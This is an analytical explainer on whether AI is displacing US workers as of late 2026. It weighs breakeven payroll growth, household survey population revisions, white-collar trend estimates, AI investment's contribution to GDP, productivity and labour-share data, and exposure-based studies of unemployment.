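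The estimates agree that breakeven job growth, the number of new jobs a month needed to keep unemployment steady, has fallen a long way. By most of these estimates, 48,000 jobs a month is more than enough to keep unemployment from rising, and unemployment did fall. But estimates made at the time have a poor record. In July 2024 the San Francisco Fed put the short-run breakeven as high as 230,000, while Murray and Vidangos now put it at 156,000 for that spring. The Chicago Fed notes that later population revisions showed the labour market had been less tight than it seemed.

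The two rows for Cheremukhin and colleagues matter most for the argument about AI. Their main estimate uses the actual participation rate, smoothed to remove monthly noise. Suppose AI makes office jobs so scarce that 30,000 people a month give up looking. Participation would fall, the estimated breakeven would fall with it, and slow hiring would then appear sufficient to keep unemployment steady. The economists acknowledge that it is hard to separate changing economic conditions from other reasons for the decline in participation. Holding participation constant removes the problem and raises the breakeven by about 33,000 jobs a month. That is more than the 20,000 jobs a month that Goldman Sachs expected exposed industries to lose to AI in 2026, so an effect of that size could lower the main estimate without being noticed.

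Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, seemed uneasy about the new arithmetic too. He said in March 2026 that his "brain understands the math" but his gut did not accept it, according to Employ America's *How the Fed is tracking jobs day*.

### What a shortage of workers can explain

David Kelly of J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that two years of 2.3% output growth should have produced about 155,000 jobs a month, but the economy added only 48,000 (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public*). He attributes the shortfall mainly to a lack of available workers after the reversal of immigration policy.

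His comparison depends on an assumption about productivity. Adding 155,000 jobs a month to payrolls of about 160 million is growth of 1.2% a year, so he must expect output per job to rise by about 1.1% a year. Adding 48,000 jobs a month is growth of less than 0.4% a year, so output per job has to rise by about 1.9%. The gap of 107,000 jobs a month is equivalent to 0.8 percentage points of extra annual growth in output per job.

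A shortage of workers explains why employers added so few people, but not how they produced 2.3% more. A country that runs short of workers ordinarily grows more slowly, and Murray and Vidangos estimated that the economy's potential growth would drop to just under 1.5% in 2026. Longer hours for existing staff, which don't require AI, explain part of the extra growth. BLS's index of total hours worked in the private sector rose by 1.3% over the year to October 2026, and a little under half of that came from the working week lengthening from 34.2 to 34.4 hours.

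Pay is a rough check on whether workers are scarce, because a shortage should make employers bid against each other and wages accelerate. But average hourly earnings rose by 3.0% in the year to November, the slowest pace since May 2021, while prices rose by 3.7%. That counts against a pure shortage and is consistent with weak demand for labour, from AI or anything else. However, openings rose by 569,000 and quits by 320,000 over the year to October while layoffs fell, all of which usually happens when workers are getting harder to find. The slowdown in payrolls is probably due mostly to fewer available workers and partly to softer demand.

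### Did a million people leave the labour force?

The household survey seems to contain much more dramatic evidence. Between November 2025 and November 2026, the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, but the labour force also shrank by about 1 million. Employment is the labour force minus the unemployed, so it changed by −1.0 + 0.9 = −0.1 million. On these figures, unemployment fell because people stopped looking for work, and hardly anyone found it. Rainey reports the 1 million decline without qualification, and it could be used to argue that AI is quietly pushing people out of the workforce.

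The figures in this calculation are rounded to the nearest 0.1 million, so the change in employment could easily be zero or −0.2 million. A much bigger problem is that the two Novembers are not comparable.

BLS scales up the survey responses using Census Bureau population estimates. Each January it switches to new estimates without revising earlier months. According to *Adjustments to Household Survey Population Estimates in January 2026* (2026), the latest switch barely changed the size of the adult population but altered its make-up. The new estimates contain fewer men aged 25 to 54, who mostly work, and more women over 65, who mostly don't. That change alone lowered the measured labour force and measured employment by 1.4 million each, without anybody leaving a job.

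| Change, November 2025 to November 2026 | As published | Due to the January revision | On a comparable basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour force | −1.0 million | −1.4 million | +0.4 million |
| Employed | −0.1 million | −1.4 million | +1.3 million |
| Unemployed | −0.9 million | 0.0 | −0.9 million |

The corrected column reverses the conclusion, showing that the labour force grew slightly and unemployment fell because more people had jobs. The correction is approximate, since part of the revision reflects a decline in migration that may have happened during the year. The figures are also subject to sampling error. In BLS tables, a change in employment over a long span has to reach roughly 1.1 million to be statistically significant, so the gain of 1.3 million only just qualifies and the labour force gain of 0.4 million does not. Still, nothing here supports a mass exit from the labour force.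 BLS's *Experimental series accounting for January 2026 population control effects* provides adjusted figures back to April 2020 for comparing years without the break.

Some people did stop working or looking. The participation rate, the share of adults in the labour force, dropped from 62.5% to 61.8%, and the revision explains 0.4 points of that. The remaining 0.3 points would be about 800,000 people, though because of rounding it could be nearer half a million. Based on Murray and Vidangos's estimate, the ageing population accounts for about 190,000 of them. Emigration explains little of the rest, because people who leave the country drop out of both the labour force and the adult population, so the rate falls only to the extent that they were more likely to work than those who stay. That leaves a few hundred thousand people who may have given up for lack of work, though this remainder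 could also be sampling error.

The best group to check for discouragement is people aged 25 to 54, because few of them are students or pensioners. If a lack of work were driving them out of the labor force, the share with jobs would fall. That share was 80.7% in March 2026, the same as its 2024 average, according to Employ America's *Estimating implied breakeven nonfarm payroll growth using the household survey*. It was also 80.7% in December 2025, 0.3 points above its level just before the pandemic (Scheid 2026). In October, BLS counted only 448,000 discouraged workers, meaning people who want a job but have stopped looking because they believe none is available.

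So a lack of work has not pushed large numbers of mid-career people out of the labour force. The 25-to-54 rate excludes younger and older people, though, and it doesn't change when a copywriter loses her job and takes a worse-paid one in a warehouse.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US avoided some of these problems by looking only at white-collar jobs. Their November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, compares the actual number of these jobs, 31.9 million in the chart that Irwin and Brown reproduce, with the 33.4 million there would have been if the 2005–19 trend had continued. The difference is the 1.5 million missing jobs.

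Extending the old trend for seven years makes the estimated shortfall very sensitive to the trend's slope. The shortfall is 4.5% of the projected total. If factors other than AI slowed white-collar employment growth to about two-thirds of a percentage point a year below that trend, they would explain the entire shortfall.

The slope of a trend line depends on its starting year. In this invented example, an occupation employs 100,000 people in 2005, 96,000 in 2010 just after a recession, 114,000 in 2019 and 118,000 in 2026. One trend line starts in 2005 and the other in 2010, and both run straight through the 2019 figure and on to 2026.

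| Trend drawn from | Growth per year | Projection for 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 to 2019 | 1,000 | 121,000 | 3,000 |
| 2010 to 2019 | 2,000 | 128,000 | 10,000 |

Starting the trend at the bottom of a recession more than triples the estimated loss, although employment in 2026 is the same either way. Starting it in 2005 is fairly reasonable because that covers a whole business cycle. But the projection runs from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it also includes the pandemic's effects on office work. A projection from April 2023 that assumed no growth would show a loss of 700,000 jobs, which is how far white-collar employment has fallen since then.

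That fall is harder to dismiss than the 1.5 million, because measuring it requires no trend line. Something specific to white-collar work has gone wrong, since the shortage of workers does not explain the fall well. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, and the immigrants who left probably mattered more to building sites and restaurants than to law firms. A shrinking labour force cannot explain the longer shortfall either. In Murray and Vidangos's series, the potential labour force grew by about 0.7% a year in both 2005–19 and 2020–26, because the immigration surge of 2022–24 offset the slump that followed.

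AI could be a cause of the decline, but the decline started only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms had done more than experiment with it. The end of pandemic over-hiring fits that date better. Recent figures are also better than the trend line. Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting as well as cleaning and temporary work, have added 269,000 jobs since October 2025.

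Whether white-collar employment is rising or falling depends as much on which jobs are counted as on the dates compared, so a claim about the trend needs to specify which jobs it covers. The *Economist* figures that AEI quoted show the United States gaining about 3 million white-collar jobs after late 2022, while Burning Glass shows a loss of 700,000 since April 2023. Both could describe the same jobs only if well over 3 million had been added in the few months before April 2023, which did not happen, so the two counts must cover different occupations or industries. The Burning Glass count is evidently narrow, with 31.9 million jobs, about a fifth of American payrolls.

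### How much displacement the totals could hide

If AI removed 50,000 American jobs every month, or 600,000 a year, the loss would be serious for the people affected and more than twice what Goldman Sachs expected for 2026. It would still be small compared with the ordinary movement of workers in and out of jobs.

| | Monthly size | 50,000 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Hires | 5.4 million | 0.9% |
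| Quits | 3.3 million | 1.5% |
| Layoffs and discharges | 1.6 million | 3.1% |
| Smallest significant change in payroll employment | 122,000 | 41% |
| Smallest significant change in household employment | 650,000 | 8% |

If firms made the cuts by not replacing people who quit, monthly hires would fall by 50,000, or less than 1%. That is less than the 67,000 by which BLS changed its count of September's hires in a routine revision a month later. If firms made the cuts through layoffs, the increase of 50,000 would be hard to detect, because monthly layoffs fell by 324,000 over the past year.

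Adding up twelve months helps only partly, because annual totals can also be revised heavily. After checking its survey against tax records, BLS lowered the number of jobs created in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, and the number for 2024 by about 550,000. Errors of that size are close to the 600,000 jobs in the example, so an economist could mistake one for the other until the revisions arrive.

The effect on unemployment would also be small. If each displaced worker took six months to find another job, 300,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time, which is less than 0.2% of the labour force. Unemployment would be 4.0% instead of 3.8%, and no one would know that it would otherwise have been lower.

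All of this assumes that nothing offsets the job losses, and usually something does. The savings from AI can create jobs elsewhere, and AI creates some work directly, for instance in building data centres. The Federal Reserve can offset losses too. When unemployment rises, it normally lowers interest rates, which encourages people to buy houses and firms to expand, until employment recovers. National employment can therefore hold fairly steady while AI replaces workers, which makes it a poor guide to whether that is happening. In late 2026 the Federal Reserve may offset fewer losses than usual, because inflation of 3.7% is far above its 2% target and makes it reluctant to cut rates. Losses from AI would be somewhat easier to see now than when inflation is low.

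The same arithmetic limits how many jobs AI could be removing. If it were removing ten times as many, 500,000 a month, it would account for nearly a third of all layoffs or would have cut hiring by 9%. If displaced workers took six months to find new jobs, 3 million more people would be out of work and unemployment would be approaching 6%. The actual figures could fit that rate of loss only if displaced workers were finding new jobs almost as fast as AI removed their old ones. But hiring is slow, and more than a quarter of the unemployed have been looking for over six months.

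## Checking how much of the growth comes from AI

People who say that AI is driving American growth may mean that companies are spending heavily on data centres and chips, or that workers produce more per hour because they use AI. Only a gain in output per hour is evidence about automation. An electrician who wires a data centre has a job because a company expects AI to pay off, and she would have that job whether or not the AI went on to replace any clerks.

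The building boom can also hide displacement in the job totals. Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman Sachs, estimated in October that employment in the industries most exposed to AI ran about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and that hiring for AI-related construction roughly filled the gap (Human Resources Director, *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow*, 2026). If AI caused that shortfall, there was a gross loss of jobs but almost no net loss.

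### How spending on AI enters GDP

GDP measures what a country produces, but the usual way to calculate it starts from what people and organisations spend:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP because the other categories include goods made abroad. Suppose a company building a data centre spends $60 million on servers from Taiwan and $40 million on American builders and electrical equipment. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million and the servers have no net effect on it.

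Servers make up much of American AI investment. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that net imports of large computers, the trade category for AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from roughly $50 billion a year through 2023. That is about 1.4% of GDP, while Goldman Sachs puts all American AI investment in 2026 at 1.8% of GDP. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, said that much of this spending adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea rather than to US GDP, according to *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year* in Tom's Guide.

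Estimates for 2025 vary widely. Gizmodo reports that Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, attributed 92% of growth in the first half of the year to information processing equipment and software. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attributed 39% of third-quarter growth to AI-related investment. Hatzius put AI's contribution over the whole year at "basically zero".

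Much of the disagreement comes from what each economist counted. Furman's share includes imported equipment, as well as computers and software unrelated to AI. It is also a share of a small amount of growth, because business output fell in the first quarter of 2025 and the first half of the year was weak overall.

*5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows*, by the investment research firm Morningstar, argues that an estimate of zero is too low even on the official figures. That estimate leaves out the buildings and non-computer equipment in data centres, as well as spending on AI services, which the national accounts treat as investment. Morningstar estimates that AI investment added 0.4 percentage points to growth in 2025 as officially measured, and that the contribution would have been 0.6 points if the statistics had captured all the computer equipment.

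Goldman also separates "measured" growth from "true" growth. As Fortune (2025) explains, the official accounts treat a semiconductor as an ingredient and count it only when somebody buys a finished product such as a laptop. Goldman calculated that AI had added $160 billion to true GDP since 2022, most of it missing from the official figures. That is about half a percent of GDP, accumulated over nearly three years. For 2026, Goldman expected AI to add 0.3 percentage points to true growth and 0.1 points to measured growth (Advisor Perspectives, 2026).

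| Estimate | Year | AI investment's contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|
| Hatzius | 2025 | "basically zero" |
| Morningstar, as measured | 2025 | 0.4 points |
| Morningstar, with all computer equipment counted | 2025 | 0.6 points |
| Goldman Sachs, as measured | 2026 | 0.1 points |
| Goldman Sachs, "true" | 2026 | 0.3 points |

Morningstar argues convincingly that the contribution isn't zero, because a data centre's walls and wiring are mostly American work. But even 0.6 percentage points is only about a quarter of recent growth. The contribution may increase, since Goldman forecasts that AI investment will reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027. Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026) reports that the bank expects AI to matter more than any other kind of business investment. A rise from 1.8% to 2.5% would mean extra spending of at least 0.7% of GDP, though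 much of it will again go on imports.

Some of the construction jobs also replace work on other projects. Profit margins on data centres are more than twice those on other building projects, which draws contractors away from homes and offices. Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026) describes how two Goldman economists tried to measure how much other investment AI spending displaces. They found that the boom had raised corporate borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and had perhaps cut other investment by $10 billion. They concluded that commentators exaggerate both the boost from AI spending and its harm to other firms.

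### Productivity since 2019

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that output per hour at businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP, grew by 2.1% a year from late 2019 to mid-2026. Total output grew by 2.5% a year and hours worked by 0.4%. Output per hour grew clearly faster than it did between 2007 and 2019, when it rose by 1.5% a year, but 2.1% is also the average since 1947.

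Quarterly productivity figures vary a lot. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The first estimate for the second quarter was 1.4%, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) gives 2.1%, which suggests an upward revision. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports 3.6% for the third quarter. That figure may rise too, because it was published before third-quarter GDP growth was revised up.

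A full year of productivity growth is a better guide to AI's effect than one quarter's jump to 3.6%. Productivity rose 2.1% from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is the same as the average since 2019, so a year of rapid progress in AI has not yet visibly sped up productivity growth.

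### How slow hiring raises measured productivity

Measured productivity can rise partly because people work fewer hours. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026), in *Q3 2026*, report that output per hour in the United Kingdom rose by 2.5% in a year, while output rose by 2.0% and hours worked fell by 0.5%. If hours had not changed, the same growth in output would have raised output per hour by 2.0%.

Hours worked in America have grown very slowly. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributes this to a labour force that is barely growing. If immigration had added 1% to hours worked and the new arrivals had produced a little less than the average worker, output would have been higher and productivity lower.

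A change in the mix of workers can also raise productivity. Imagine an economy in which 80 people each produce $100 of goods an hour and 20 people each produce $40, for an average of $88. If five of the lower-output workers leave the country, the average rises by nearly 3%, to about $90.50, although total output falls and nobody works any faster. This probably happened on a small scale when immigrants left jobs in restaurants and on building sites.

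GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth*, a commentary from an investment firm, attributes much of the 2025 improvement to this arithmetic. It adds that AI investment raises output while requiring little labour, so the spending boom can lift measured productivity before anyone uses the new data centres. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) sees a lasting change in the gap between output and hours, and lists more efficient firms, better use of existing staff and early gains from AI as possible causes. Any of these could produce a persistent gap, so high productivity growth alone does not show that AI is replacing workers.

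### How much of the gain economists credit to AI

冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, cites Furman's estimate that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. Growth of 2.1% a year instead of 1.5% leaves productivity about 4% higher after six and a half years, so by his estimate AI accounts for about an eighth of the improvement.

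His estimate also gives a rough limit on displacement. If firms had used the whole gain to employ fewer people rather than produce more, they would have needed about 0.5% fewer workers. On payrolls of about 160 million, that is 800,000 jobs, well short of a loss of 2 million. Actual displacement could be higher, because a programmer who takes a less productive job lowers the average and hides part of the gain.

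The St. Louis Fed's estimate is higher. According to Fortune (2026), its economists calculated that generative AI raised productivity by 1.1% between 2022 and late 2024. Productivity grew by about 4% over those two years, so AI would account for more than a quarter of that growth, though Fortune calls the gain modest. Using this estimate in the same calculation would raise the limit on displacement to nearly 1.8 million jobs.

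The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that work involving generative AI made up 4.1% of all working hours in late 2024. For AI to have raised overall productivity by 1.1%, people would have had to get about 27% more done in those hours. A study of management consultants found gains of 12% to 25%, and in an experiment on writing tasks, ChatGPT cut completion times by nearly 40%. So 1.1% is possible, but only if ordinary office work benefits about as much as the tasks researchers chose for their experiments. The share of hours had risen to 5.7% by mid-2025 and is surely higher now, which leaves room for a larger effect in 2026.

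Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks the gains mostly predate the AI boom. Roytburg reports that Daco credits a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and firms trimming staff after the pandemic. Morningstar agrees about the timing and suggests that firms bought labour-saving technology because workers were hard to find. By its broader measure, productivity growth averaged 1.9% a year from 2020 to 2025, compared with 1.0% in the 2010s.

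The most recent years fit Daco's view fairly well. Productivity across all businesses, including farms, rose by 3.0% in 2024, 2.2% in 2025 and 2.1% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If AI were the main source of these gains, they should have grown rather than shrunk as more people used better models. AI could still have contributed more each year while other sources faded, for example if firms had finished trimming their pandemic-era staff.

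Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, makes a different objection, which depends on *total factor productivity*. This is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for extra labour and extra capital, where capital means equipment, buildings and software. In its simplest form:

Growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour)

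Suppose output per hour grows by 2.1%, capital per hour grows by 4%, and capital receives 40% of income. Extra capital then accounts for 1.6 percentage points of the growth (0.4 × 4%). The remaining 0.5 points are growth in total factor productivity, which economists often attribute to better technology and methods.

Mihov told Yicai in July, before the strong third quarter, that total factor productivity did not drive the gains of 2024 and 2025 and was falling in 2026. GSFM also cites a San Francisco Fed measure, adjusted for how hard firms work their staff and machines, that suggested a slowdown. But Goldman Sachs attributes most of the faster productivity growth of the past five years to total factor productivity. Mihov and Goldman could both be right, because Goldman's period includes years that Mihov leaves out.

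Mihov's finding is good evidence against an "AI miracle" that makes the whole economy more efficient without extra investment, but weaker evidence against AI replacing workers. When a firm buys servers and software and lets half its call-centre staff go, its capital per hour worked rises, so the formula attributes much of the gain to capital. If the new system is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces, total factor productivity hardly changes, even though the jobs are gone. Data centres that firms have built but aren't yet fully using also temporarily lower total factor productivity.

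### Industries where output rises and payrolls shrink

Averages for the whole economy could hide a strong effect in a few industries. *Human Resources Director* reports calculations by Eric Basmajian, founder of the research firm EPB Research, that combine the three industries economists usually regard as the heaviest users of AI: information, professional services and finance.

| | Output per worker, growth per year, 2005–22 | Since the end of 2022 |
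|---|---|---|
| Information, professional services and finance | 2.2% | about 5% |
| Rest of the private economy | 0.9% | 1.4% |

The three industries have about 15% of jobs but produce roughly a quarter of private output, so their extra growth of 2.8 points a year adds about 0.7 points a year to growth in the private economy. The improvement in all other industries adds about 0.4. If AI caused all of the extra growth in the three industries, it would have raised private-sector productivity by about 2.5% since the end of 2022, which is five times Furman's figure.

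AI probably did not cause all of the growth. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Kansas City Fed study (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026), found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the recent productivity gains. Productivity grew faster in industries that had adopted more AI, but differences in adoption explained little of the change in how much each industry contributed to the national total, so some industries pulled ahead largely for other reasons.

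The information sector, which includes software, telecoms and data processing, is the most striking case. Its output rose by 35% between late 2022 and mid-2026 while its payrolls fell by 10%, or about 300,000 jobs. Output per job therefore rose by 50% (1.35 ÷ 0.90 = 1.5). Job cuts account for only about a quarter of that increase, and higher output accounts for the rest.

But productivity in this sector was already growing quickly before ChatGPT. Output per job is about 19% above its 2005–22 trend, which means the old trend alone would have produced a rise of about 26%. Some of the remaining 19% probably comes from selling AI as a product. Morningstar estimates that American companies sold perhaps $100 billion of AI services in 2025. A company that rents out a chatbot can double its sales without doubling its staff, so its output per job rises even if AI has not taken over any employee's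 tasks.

Stephen Brown of Capital Economics concludes in Fortune (2026) that AI is making "a large contribution to productivity growth", because these firms kept cutting jobs while their output boomed. He concedes that the early job cuts in technology were a correction of pandemic over-hiring. Such a correction should not take four years, so his argument is stronger for 2025 and 2026 than for 2023.

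John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* is more doubtful. According to *Human Resources Director*, he found that the upturn began in 2022, when interest rates rose, well before firms had AI agents. The improvement also barely shows up in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where companies can buy the same AI tools. If the tools alone were responsible, more of the gain should have appeared there, although American firms may be using them more intensively.

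Goldman also found in October that American industries outside manufacturing that rely more on AI had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. Both relationships were statistically significant. But industries that use a lot of AI also tend to have hired too many people in 2021, so the correlation doesn't show that AI is the cause.

### Labour's share of income

Automation may also be visible in how firms divide their income. The labour share is the percentage of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits. When a machine takes over a task, the income from that task goes to the machine's owner, so the labour share can fall even if wages rise. The labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Profit margins reached a record at the same time, according to Roytburg.

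The labour share depends on three things:

Labour share = hourly pay ÷ (output per hour × price of output)

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay across all businesses rose by 3.5%, output per hour by 2.1% and the price of output by 4.7%. Labor's share of output therefore fell by about 3.3% of its previous value (3.5 − 2.1 − 4.7 = −3.3). Productivity growth was close to its recent average, but prices rose unusually fast after a jump in the cost of oil. If prices had risen by 2.4%, as they did in 2025, the share would have fallen by only about 1%. Its record low is therefore mostly a result of prices rising faster than pay, and is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers.

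The labour share has drifted downward since about 2000, so the longer decline needs another explanation. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer, economists at the pro-labour Economic Policy Institute, blame employers' power over workers. They argue that policy decisions held down wages for most workers by weakening unions and letting inflation erode the federal minimum wage, and that technology had little to do with it. Their subject is wages, but the argument extends to the labour share, because employers who can hold pay growth below productivity growth keep more of the income.

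If AI is causing the labour share to fall, it should fall most where firms use AI heavily, and those firms should need fewer hours for the same output. If the cause is instead that employers have gained bargaining power, pay should also lag in warehouses and restaurants, where AI does little of the work. Slow hiring strengthens employers in every industry, whatever its cause. Nicole Cervi, an economist at Wells Fargo, told Marketplace that people usually change jobs for higher pay or a better fit for their skills, and that the lack of movement between jobs may be holding back wages and productivity.

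## Comparing workers exposed to AI with other workers

National totals combine the effects of AI with those of interest rates, tariffs and immigration. To separate them, economists compare groups of workers within the same economy. If AI is putting people out of work, unemployment should have risen more among bookkeepers, whose tasks AI can often do, than among roofers, whose tasks it can't.

### How the comparison works

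Researchers start by scoring tasks. A US Department of Labor database lists the tasks in each occupation, and *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts 18,796 occupation-task pairs. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper led by OpenAI researchers. A task scores 1 if a chatbot alone could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, 0.5 if that would require extra software or the ability to process images, and 0 otherwise.

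The next step is to average the scores into one number for each occupation, usually giving more weight to tasks that take more time. Here is an invented office job:

| Task | Share of working time | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters and reports | 40% | 1 |
| Searching the firm's own records | 30% | 0.5 |
| Meeting clients in person | 30% | 0 |

Exposure = (0.4 × 1) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0) = 0.55

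Researchers then attach these numbers to people in the household survey, using each person's current occupation or, for the unemployed, their last one. They rank workers by exposure and compare how unemployment changed in the top and bottom groups after ChatGPT's release in November 2022:

Estimated effect = change in unemployment among exposed workers − change among unexposed workers

Economists call this a *difference-in-differences* estimate. They compare changes in unemployment rather than levels because office workers had lower unemployment than construction workers long before ChatGPT existed. The method assumes that, without AI, unemployment would have risen by the same number of percentage points in both groups.

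### Unemployment in exposed occupations

*AI and Jobs*, an August 2025 study by Eckhardt and Goldschlag for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between 2022 and the beginning of 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. The estimated effect of exposure is therefore −0.64 points, the opposite of what displacement should produce.

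Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main exposure measure relies on about 2,000 online gig workers, who judged how closely different uses of AI relate to human abilities. They repeated the analysis with four other measures. One compares the wording of AI patents with job descriptions, and the other three use people or language models to score tasks. The trends were broadly similar, but under two of the measures unemployment rose slightly more among the most exposed workers than among everyone else, by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. In a fifth of the labour force, a difference of that size equals 70,000 to 100,000 people.

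Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal at SIEPR extended the main analysis into 2026 and found that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the workers most exposed to AI and 0.85 points among the least exposed. They interpreted this as a sign of a generally weaker labour market rather than of job losses caused by AI.

The two sets of results are less reassuring when compared. Between early 2025 and 2026, unemployment rose by about half a percentage point among the most exposed workers (0.77 − 0.30) and hardly changed among the least exposed. This pattern would fit AI having begun to displace people as it improved. But the federal job cuts of 2025 also fell largely on office workers. The earlier comparison also ended in winter, when many construction workers are out of work, so it may have exaggerated the rise among the least exposed. The shift could also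 be due to chance.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, which Anthropic published in March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory combined exposure scores with records of what people use Claude for. They counted a task as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and the task appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude. They gave full weight to fully automated uses and half weight to uses in which Claude assisted a person. Computer programmers had the highest coverage, at 75% of their work. About 30% of workers, including cooks, bartenders and lifeguards, had no coverage.

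Massenkoff and McCrory found that unemployment had risen slightly more since ChatGPT's release among the most exposed quarter of workers than among the group with no coverage, but the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

It isn't obvious how much of a job AI must cover before employment falls. If the parts of a job depend closely on each other, firms may need nearly as many people until AI can do every part. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore varied the definition of "exposed" from the top half of workers to the top 5%. They also replaced the survey with unemployment benefit claims. They found no clear effect in any of these tests.

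### Changes in the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looks at employment instead of unemployment. It tracks the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If an economy goes from 50 clerks and 50 builders to 47 clerks and 53 builders, 3% of workers are in a different occupation from before. The lab's researchers reasoned in an article for Brookings that large-scale automation should leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk.

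In October 2025 the lab reported no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) says the pattern in the occupational mix looked similar to the one when personal computers and the early internet arrived. The lab's update of 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* adds that changes in the occupational mix had not clearly followed AI's arrival.

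Two years of consistent results count against a rapid reorganisation of work. But the test is not very sensitive. If AI moved 600,000 people a year out of exposed occupations and into others, the occupational mix would change by less than 0.4% of employment, on top of changes that happen for other reasons. The choice of period also matters. According to a separate research review from Brookings, the mix changed faster between 2019 and 2024 than in several earlier decades, though more slowly than in the 1940s and 1950s, when many people left farming. The 2019 to 2024 period includes the pandemic, so AI is not the obvious explanation for the faster change.

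At least one study has found large effects. As *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes, Dominski and Lee rated AI systems at five stages of capability, then compared late 2022 and early 2023 with the same months two years later. Highly exposed occupations had lost employment, and their workers had higher unemployment and shorter hours. Each 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. At that rate, employment in two occupations 50 points apart in exposure would have diverged by 28 to 42 points in two years. That would have transformed the mix of occupations, and the Yale researchers found nothing like that. Dominski and Lee may be right about the direction of the effect, but AI alone probably did not cause a change of that size.

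### The smallest effect these studies could detect

Estimates from a survey have a margin of error, so every study has a smallest detectable effect, the smallest true change it could tell apart from chance. Massenkoff and McCrory put theirs at roughly 1 percentage point of extra unemployment in the most exposed quarter of workers. In a labour force of about 172 million, that means:

Most exposed quarter = 172 million × 25% = 43 million people  
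1% of 43 million = 430,000 people

AI could therefore have added about 430,000 people to the unemployed without the study detecting it. That would raise the national unemployment rate by only 0.25 percentage points.

A larger shock would be visible. Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubles from 3% to 6%. That would add about 1.3 million unemployed people, three times the detection limit.

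Even 430,000 may be too low. If the limit of 1 point comes from a standard 95% confidence interval, a true effect of 1 point would produce a statistically significant result only about half the time. The effect would have to be about 1.4 points, or 600,000 people, to have an 80% chance of being detected.

If AI eliminated 20,000 jobs a month in exposed industries, as Goldman Sachs expected, and each person took six months to find another job, 120,000 people would be unemployed at any time as a result. Even if they all came from the most exposed quarter of workers, that group's unemployment rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points, far too little for Massenkoff and McCrory to detect. Their result is therefore almost no evidence against a loss of that size, but it is good evidence against a loss of 2 million jobs, because even if half of those people had already found other work, unemployment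 in the most exposed quarter would be up by more than 2 points.

These averages could also hide an effect on a small group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, but these workers are a small part of the exposed workforce.

### Disagreement about who is exposed

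Most of these studies found no effect, so their most important weaknesses are those that could have hidden one, such as putting workers in the wrong group. Suppose AI has raised unemployment by 2 percentage points among people whose work it can actually do. If those people make up 60% of the group labelled exposed and 20% of the group labelled unexposed, the measured effect is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 points, which is below the detection limit.

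Researchers disagree considerably about which workers belong in which group. Much depends on tasks that AI could speed up only with extra software, which usually score 0.5. If they scored 0, the invented office job above would have an exposure of 0.40 instead of 0.55. If they scored 1, it would be 0.70. Mouchel and his co-authors at MIT applied this range to the *GPTs are GPTs* scores and counted the Americans in occupations with an exposure above 0.5:

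| Score for tasks that need extra software | Workers in exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million |
| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million |

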